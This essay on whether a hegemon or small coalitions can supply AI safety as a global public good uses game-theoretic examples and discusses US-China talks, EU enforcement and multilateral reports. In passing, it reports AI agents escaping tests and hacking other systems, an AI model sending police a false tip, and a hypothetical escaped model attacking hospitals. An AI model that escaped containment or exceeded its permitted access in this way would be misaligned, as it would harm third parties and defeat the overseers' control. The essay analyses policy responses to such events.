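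Suppose a leader's AI industry exposes other countries to an expected harm of 100, and the leader's safety work removes 60 of it. Other countries are then 60 better off than if the industry did no safety work, but 40 worse off than if the industry did not exist. If the leader's government mentions only the 60, its claim is true but omits most of what other countries want to know.

The industry may also do a lot of good abroad, through better medicine or cheaper software. If that good is worth 150, the other countries gain 110 after subtracting the remaining harm of 40. This is a good argument for AI, but it does not make the filter a gift. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people. One country might get the medicine while another suffers the cyberattack.

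Some of the goods in the historical cases were gifts in this sense and others were partly repairs.

| What the leader supplies | Where the danger came from | Gift or clean-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Money for smallpox eradication | Nature | Gift |
| Payments to poorer countries under the Montreal Protocol | Mostly the rich countries' own chemicals | Largely clean-up |
| Dollar swap lines in 2008 | American mortgages and European banks' borrowing | Some of each |
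| Tests of an American model before release | The American developer | Clean-up |
| A published method that makes foreign models safer | Foreign developers | Gift |
| Help for a foreign hospital in testing a Chinese model | The Chinese developer and the hospital's own choices | Gift |

The same research can serve a laboratory's own interests and provide a public good. If an American laboratory finds a way to stop models from deceiving their users, it fixes its own product by applying the method and gives the method away by publishing it.

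The distinction affects who should pay. Blomquist and colleagues define safe development partly as protection from the "negative externalities" of AI systems, or harms to people outside the transaction. Economists usually want whoever causes such a harm to bear its cost. If states treat all AI safety as a global public good to which every country should contribute, a government in Nairobi could end up paying to reduce a risk that companies in San Francisco created and profited from. Kindleberger's complaint about free riders would be unfair to that government if it refused to pay, because others created the risk.

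Whether a leader created the risks it reduces also affects how much credit it can claim. Kindleberger wanted the stabilizer to bear an undue share of the burden. A state that reduces only the risks from its own companies is bearing its due share, or less. It starts to lead in his sense when it also helps with risks it did not create.

### Would rivals create the danger anyway?

American companies and officials often reply that the danger would exist without them, because if American developers stopped, Chinese ones would continue, perhaps with less care. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that export controls on chips might leave only the United States and its allies with the most capable models, at least for a time, and that this would be safer than if China had them too.

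The reply depends on how likely a rival would be to take the leader's place. In the example, the leader leaves other countries with an expected harm of 40 after its safety work. Suppose a rival in its place would leave them with 80, and they would face no harm if no rival replaced it. If a rival were certain to replace the leader, the other countries would be 40 better off with the leader. If the chance were only 30%, their expected harm without the leader would be 24, so the leader would make them 16 worse off. At a chance of 50%, they would be equally well off with or without the leader.

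Somebody else would probably build comparable systems, since Chinese developers are only months behind. But their progress depends partly on the leader's. They have learned from American publications, and in 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models in training. American successes also persuaded investors and governments elsewhere to spend more. The present gap is therefore weak evidence of how fast Chinese developers would have moved alone.

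Timing matters even if the rival is sure to arrive. If it would have needed two more years, other countries would have had that long to train evaluators and repair old software. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, mostly with the help of its own AI, suggests that leading companies are shortening that time for everyone.

A Chinese developer can make the same argument just as well, saying that the Americans will build dangerous systems whatever China does and pointing to the same evidence. If both governments reason this way, each treats the other's effort as fixed, and together they produce the race they both call inevitable. A government that sincerely regretted the race would be willing to slow down if its rival verifiably did the same. If it refused those terms, it would be racing for some other reason, such as profit or military advantage.

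The existence of a rival also doesn't change who is responsible. A factory owner who pollutes a river must clean it even if a competitor would have polluted it otherwise. The competitor affects how much worse off the factory makes the people downstream, and so whether they should want it to close, but not who owes them a filter. Some of the harm has nothing to do with rivals. If Anthropic had supervised its model more closely, no Chinese developer would have sent the Philadelphia police a false tip instead.

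The reply therefore shows why a careful leader may be better than none, if the leader really is more careful, but it does not excuse the avoidable risks that the leader itself creates.

Tilly's history also has a more hopeful side. European rulers needed their subjects' taxes and soldiers, so when those subjects resisted, rulers had to concede protection and restraints on their own conduct. Other countries have some bargaining power over the United States too. The European Union is a very large market, a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company produces most of those chips. Poorer countries have much less to bargain with, and they would depend on whatever these stronger ones obtained.

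### Telling leadership from domination

Motives are hard to observe, and every hegemon describes itself as a leader. Its conduct is easier to check.

| What to look at | Sign of leadership | Sign of domination |
|---|---|---|
| Access for rivals | Rivals get the goods that they could not easily misuse | Only allies and customers get them |
| A change of government | Supply continues under leaders who dislike their predecessors | Supply depends on one president or party |
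| Conditions | They protect the good itself | They serve unrelated interests of the supplier |
| A voice for recipients | Recipients can change the priorities and contest decisions | The supplier consults them after it has decided |
| The leader's own risk-taking | The leader accepts delay or cost to reduce dangers that fall on others | It restrains others and exempts itself |

Sharing a good with rivals is a demanding test of leadership, because a hegemon may help its allies simply to keep them as allies. The United States met this test when it decided to share the early nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. Refusing to share does not prove domination when a rival could turn the good into a weapon or a better product, so the test is fairest for goods such as incident protocols, where this danger is small. In AI, the published research is open to rivals, but the main network of government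 institutes still has no Chinese member.

A change of government shows how far other countries can rely on a hegemon's supply of public goods. America's testing institute, for example, has recently stopped publishing its research. Continuity is not enough to distinguish leadership from domination, though, since successive governments may also keep up exploitation that is profitable.

The purpose of a hegemon's conditions matters more than their number. An evaluator that lends a secret test suite and forbids the borrower to publish the questions is protecting the suite. If it also requires the borrower to buy American models, it is using the suite to sell those models. The Federal Reserve's terms for its 2008 swap lines were mostly protective, since they served to get the dollars back. Its choice of recipients is harder to defend as protection.

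Occasions when the leader gave way are evidence that recipients have a voice. Britain won real concessions at Bretton Woods, although it depended on American loans. Members of the institutes' network can discuss common methods, but no foreign government is known to have had a say in the American framework for testing models before release. The health ministry would benefit more from a right to contest a withdrawal like the one in June than from another invitation to a conference.

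The leader's restraint on its own risk-taking is the most important of these signs in AI, because the leader is a source of the danger. But restraint is easy to misread, because a government may also hold back a model to protect its own networks, keep it from foreigners or punish a company, and outsiders could mistake any of these for caution. The evidence would be much stronger if the United States delayed an American model because of a danger mainly to people abroad, published the reason, and applied the same standard to the next company.

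## Supply when no single state dominates

The charge of domination holds only if one state is far enough ahead to dominate. To supply public goods, that state must also be willing to pay for them, and other states must accept its lead. In AI, the United States and China each meet only some of these conditions.

### Does AI have a hegemon?

The United States has a wide lead in computing power. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three quarters of the computing power of known AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15% in China. Washington wants to keep that lead. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI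 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is still the second-tier H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few of them because they are trying to build their own, and that they are probably many years behind.

Chinese developers have perhaps a fifth of the American computing power, but their models are only months behind. The gap in spending is also smaller than the gap in computing power. Wilkinson and colleagues put China's expected AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion and private investment in the United States at $110 billion, though the American figure excludes government money.

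The stronger state seems less willing to provide safety. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi Jinping urging AI safeguards at the White House in September, while Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But Xi's position requires China to give up less. A state that is behind gains from limits on the leading state, so its calls for limits are weak evidence that it would make sacrifices for safety.

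Other states accept leadership from both powers when it commits them to little. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI, one drafted by the United States and the other by China, each with more than a hundred co-sponsors. Countries divide when membership means sharing test methods. The network of government institutes consists of the United States and its partners, without China.

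Private companies also hold much of the capacity that makes a state look like a hegemon. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, corporations rather than states increasingly control access to computing power and frontier models, as well as the direction of research. The US government can still stop a company, as it did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it is much harder to make a company do good safety research or explain its results to foreigners. Washington's power over AI is therefore mostly the power to withhold it, which is more useful for dominating other states than for leading them.

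The United States is a hegemon in computing power. It is also a hegemon in AI models relative to every country except China, over which its lead is too short to count. Its government has not shown a steady will to supply safety to the world. If the theory is right that public goods need a hegemon with both the means and the will to provide them, the prospects for AI safety are poor.

### Why a small group may be enough

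Snidal argued in 1985 that hegemonic stability theory is wrong to claim that public goods require a dominant state. He applied Olson's idea of intermediate groups to a world after hegemony. His k-group is the smallest set of states whose joint gain from a good exceeds its cost, where k is the number of states in the set. In a privileged group k is one, because a single state gains enough to supply the good alone.

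Suppose again that a safety programme costs 100 and is worth 200 to the world. State A gets 30% of the benefit, or 60, and state B gets 25%, or 50. Neither will pay 100 alone. Together they gain 110, so they can pay for the programme and come out 10 ahead, even if nobody else contributes.

They still have to divide the bill.

| A pays | B pays | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
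| 55 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

Splitting the cost equally leaves B with nothing, even though it sounds fair. Each state wants the other to pay the larger share, and each can threaten to withdraw. If they argue for too long, the world loses a programme worth 200 over a difference of 10. The remaining countries would get 90 from the programme without contributing.

More potential payers can make this worse. Suppose state C also gets 25% of the benefit. If A paid 40 and B and C paid 30 each, each state would gain 20. But B knows that A and C could fund the programme without it, and B would then get 50 without paying. C knows that A and B could do the same. If both hold back, A cannot pay alone and the programme fails.

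Snidal thought a hegemon's decline could help the supply of public goods. While the hegemon provides a good alone, other large states have no reason to contribute. Once it is too weak or unwilling to do so, they know the good depends on their contributions.

How large the group must be in AI depends on who benefits. If states benefited in proportion to their share of world output, the United States would get about 25% of the benefit, the European Union 18% and China 17%. For a programme costing 100, the smallest group would be as follows.

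| Worth to the world | US gain | EU gain | Chinese gain | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 36 | 34 | All three |
| 300 | 75 | 54 | 51 | Any two of them |
| 500 | 125 | 90 | 85 | The United States alone |

Economic output is a crude proxy for how much a country would benefit from AI safety, because the harm from an AI catastrophe would not be proportional to a country's wealth. Even so, the EU and China could pay for a programme worth three times its cost without the United States and still gain. This holds for research, which any rich group of states can fund, but not for goods that depend on the weakest link. No coalition, however rich, can make frontier AI safe without the states that host the frontier developers.

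### Repetition and monitoring

Even states that have agreed on their shares may not contribute them. Keohane's *After Hegemony* explains how they might come to trust one another without a hegemon to enforce their agreement.

Suppose A and B can run their programme at any scale, and each unit of spending brings A 0.6 units of benefit and B 0.5. If A pays 55 a year and B pays 45, each gains a net 5. If A secretly stops paying, the programme shrinks to 45, and A gains 27 that year instead of 5.

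This changes over a longer period. If B responds by ending the programme for good, A gains 27 once but gives up 5 a year, so after six years it would have done better to keep contributing. If B takes two years to notice, A gains 54, and its losses take eleven years to exceed that. Repetition therefore gives states a reason to cooperate only if they can see fairly quickly who is cheating.

Keohane argued that international institutions help states cooperate when no single state dominates. They make bargaining easier, tell each government what the others are doing, and ensure that breaking a promise damages a state's reputation, though they rarely force states to do anything. One of his cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after the Arab embargo. He found that it did little to restrain the panic buying of 1979 but helped calm the market a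 year later, when Iran and Iraq went to war.

Two features of AI weaken the argument. First, AI has inherited almost no institutions. Keohane thought institutions were easier to maintain than to create, and many of those he studied dated from the years of American dominance. Second, repetition supports cooperation only if governments expect the game to continue, so believing that the race will end decisively undermines cooperation even if the belief is mistaken. Wilkinson and colleagues describe American and Chinese leaders as competing for a form of AI that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. If A expects such a victory in three years, cooperation is worth only 15 to it and cheating is worth 27.

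### When followers start to lead

Hausken and Plümper modelled the change from one leader to several. Their players are the United States, the European Community and Japan, and the public good is a stable world economy. Either the United States supplies it alone as a hegemon, or at least two of the three supply it as joint leaders.

Each player's benefit is ten times its share of the advanced economies' output. The good costs 4.2 if one player provides it. If two provide it, they also have to coordinate, which costs another 2.4, so each pays 3.3. In 1960 the United States had about half of total output, the EC 35% and Japan 5%. By 1975 the American share had fallen to 40% and Japan's had risen to 15%.

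| Year and supplier | US | EC | Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, US alone | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 1960, US and EC | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1975, US alone | −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 1975, US and EC | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

On this account, a follower starts to lead when it can no longer free ride. In 1960 the United States would have preferred European help but still gained by leading alone, so the EC had every reason to contribute nothing and keep its payoff of 3.5. By 1975 the United States lost by leading alone, so the EC could no longer get 3.5. It had to choose between a payoff of 0.2 as a joint leader and zero if no one provided the good.

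The outcome in 1975 is fragile because nobody leading is also an equilibrium. If each side expects the other to hold back, neither gains by moving first. Hausken and Plümper expect a gap between the end of hegemony and the start of joint leadership while the large states argue over the costs, and they doubt that joint leaders would act reliably in an emergency. The EC also gains very little by helping to lead, and would have lost slightly if the good had cost 10% more. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and cannot measure what happened.

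Another solution is for other states to pay one leader to continue. In both years, the three players' combined result would have been better if the United States had led alone, because that saves the cost of coordination. If the EC had paid the United States 1 to keep leading in 1975, the results would have been 0.8 and 2.5, better for both than joint leadership. Other governments might similarly pay part of the cost of an American AI testing centre in return for its findings. That would be cheaper than building their own, if they could rely on the centre to report honestly.

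Recent events fit the mechanism reasonably well. European organizations built alternatives to the American catalogue of software flaws only after it nearly lost its funding. Britain organized a large fund for alignment research when no American government body had done so.

### Two hegemons at once

In the theory of dual hegemony, rival powers can supply public goods without dividing the costs or trusting each other, which avoids the problems of the k-group. *Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* argues that the United States and China now specialize, with China supplying public goods related to trade and the United States those related to international security. Each encourages openness and investment, so other states benefit from both.

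In a loose parallel, American AI developers and evaluators know the most about the dangers of frontier models, and some of that knowledge is public. Chinese developers release the best models that anyone can download, which lets researchers everywhere study the internals of a capable system. A laboratory in Brazil could use an American testing method on a Chinese model without permission from either government.

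The Chinese contribution is also partly a danger. Bengio and colleagues point out that downloadable models have played a part in many cases of misuse, and that users can remove their safeguards. The parallel also fails where dual hegemony depends on a division of labour. A navy that protects shipping and a government that finances ports do not interfere with each other, but American and Chinese developers compete to build the same thing. Two separate suppliers may produce plenty of research without slowing the race between them, which requires both to act together.

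### What others already supply

Several efforts do not wait for either power to lead.

| Effort | Who pays or organizes | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain funds the secretariat | Over 100 experts; more than 30 countries and international bodies back it | A regular review of the evidence on AI risks |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries in 2026 | Research priorities and advice on managing AI agents |
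| EU evaluation powers | The EU; developers bear the cost of complying | The European Commission and companies that offer models in the EU | Evaluations, orders to change or withdraw a model, fines |
| Chinese offers of shared governance | China, mostly | Chinese institutions, with some foreign researchers and bodies | Action plans and a proposed international organization |

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Anyone can read it for free, so it is a public good in the strict sense. It also does not need a leader's permission, since TIME magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second, and the report came out anyway. But the report reviews what others have published, so if a developer redacts its most informative evidence, as Anthropic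 did with METR's assessment, the next edition will lack that evidence too.

The Singapore Consensus shows how much a small state can do as a host. Singapore brought scientists together in April 2025 and again in May 2026. Contributors to the 2026 document include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials or researchers from public institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and China also took part, but the list of contributors includes no American government body.

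In 2025 the participants sorted safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. A year later they added the resilience of society, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone would not be enough. A companion document sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires. This work helps funders avoid gaps and duplication, but others have to pay for the research it lists. Bengio and colleagues say that competitors would lose little or nothing by sharing much of what researchers learn. That is plausible for incident procedures but doubtful for alignment methods that improve performance.

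The EU can compel AI developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). The AI Act lets it evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.

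These powers come from the size of the European market. A developer that repairs a model to satisfy European regulators will probably sell the repaired version elsewhere, so a clinic in Malawi may benefit from a test that Europeans paid for. The developer could instead keep its newest model out of Europe. The test's findings may also stay confidential, in which case the clinic would not know that its model is safer.

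In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues described the EU as retreating from safety towards competitiveness, but news from the autumn suggests otherwise. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web had noted in October that some lawyers think a research exemption covers such tests. The Commission has enforcement powers, but they are untested, and the first case may decide whether they cover unreleased models.

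China's government has made its offers mainly through the United Nations and bodies of its own. In 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, present a version of this programme for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. They want a system centred on the UN that would give developing countries a larger voice and more equal access to AI. One researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from Cambridge led the work. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other Chinese companies, but no American developer of frontier models.

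Many poorer countries have good reason to like this offer, since the institutes' network has only ten, mostly rich, members. But the offer is not neutral, because Zeng and colleagues criticize export controls and "technological blockades", American policies that hurt China in particular. So far the programme consists more of plans than of tests, tools or money for research. China could supply the tests, tools and money without American consent, but any rule to bind American developers would need it.

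These efforts supply summaries, priorities, some legal pressure and many proposals. None gives the world much evidence from inside frontier developers, and only the EU can require them to provide it.

### Deadlock or an opening

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London research institute Chatham House, think the leading states will not agree on much unless a crisis forces them to. The United States hosts the largest companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no reason to accept limits in a treaty. China cannot accept checks that would let outsiders see the weights of its models or how its developers train them. Smaller countries worry about losing access to the technology and have become less keen on strict rules.

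They argue that international rules have come from disasters more often than from foresight. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. They therefore want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties, giving national institutes a formal role in emergencies and opening private channels with each other.

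The 1930s are an awkward case for this argument. The banking crisis of 1931 was severe enough to get any government's attention, but countries responded by raising tariffs and forming blocs. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises do not reliably produce good rules, and cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. A disaster seems most likely to help when institutions already exist and someone is ready to lead them, so it may not replace the leadership Kindleberger wanted.

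By September 2026 some observers were a little more hopeful. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch advised low, but not zero, expectations for the coming summit between Trump and Xi. Over the summer, AI models had broken out of their tests at developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot, so both governments could see that they shared the problem. Welch noted Trump's mixed messages, including a post that read "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but thought the talks might at least lay a foundation for later.

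After the summit, 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months before. It quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could begin building trust while Washington moved slowly.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026.

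| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May, Beijing | The leaders discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing |
| September, trade talks | Officials held a first dialogue on AI |
| 23–25 September, Washington | Both sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| 16 November | The United States tightened its chip controls |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | The leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

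Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, argued that the lack of results in Beijing was a reason for caution about the Washington summit. The September summit did produce an agreement to hold a dialogue. The White House and China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026), both announced it, which gives the agreement more weight than one side's claim would. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs but cited experts who thought working groups could keep problems from escalating.

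The channel is the closest thing yet to joint supply by the two leading AI states. If a Chinese model escaped and began breaking into American hospitals, a quick warning from Beijing could save lives and prevent Washington from mistaking an accident for an attack. China would want the same warning in return. Each side gains a lot and the channel requires very little of either, so a k-group of two should form most easily here. The channel is also one of the protocols that rivals can share at low risk.

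The two governments have so far announced few details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the Shenzhen summit that they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese commentary similarly noted that the two sides had yet to define a serious loss of control, set a deadline for reporting one, decide which details to share or agree on consequences for staying silent. Without those rules, a government could miss or withhold an alert and deny having broken any promise, which is the problem Keohane's institutions are supposed to solve.

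Even a working channel would be a club good with two members. A third country whose hospitals were under attack would benefit if the warning helped stop the model, but it would have no right to receive the warning.

Evaluation capacity might come next. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges of good practice for testing advanced models before release. He said the two countries could show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". In Shenzhen nine days later, he instead stressed the agreement on military decisions, which extends a promise that Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The agreement could prevent a catastrophe, but it provides no safety research,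 testing or incident information. Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and another time only to major operations.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails but doesn't say what they are. Neither it nor AsiaOne reports that the November session of the AI dialogue took place. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described that session as set for November.

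Concern about relative gains explains much of this pattern. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before Trump sat down with Xi, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments have agreed on measures that don't affect the balance between them and put off those that might. The deadlock Chatham House described therefore still holds for limits on frontier AI, but not for warnings and talks. The summer's incidents may have helped, which would mean that events short of a catastrophe can bring some limited cooperation.

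The Caixin article, by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the next round of talks take up a harder subject, what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would apply to American and Chinese companies alike, and countries that import their models would benefit without taking part in the talks. Each government would also need a way to check the other's developers without seeing their models' weights. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
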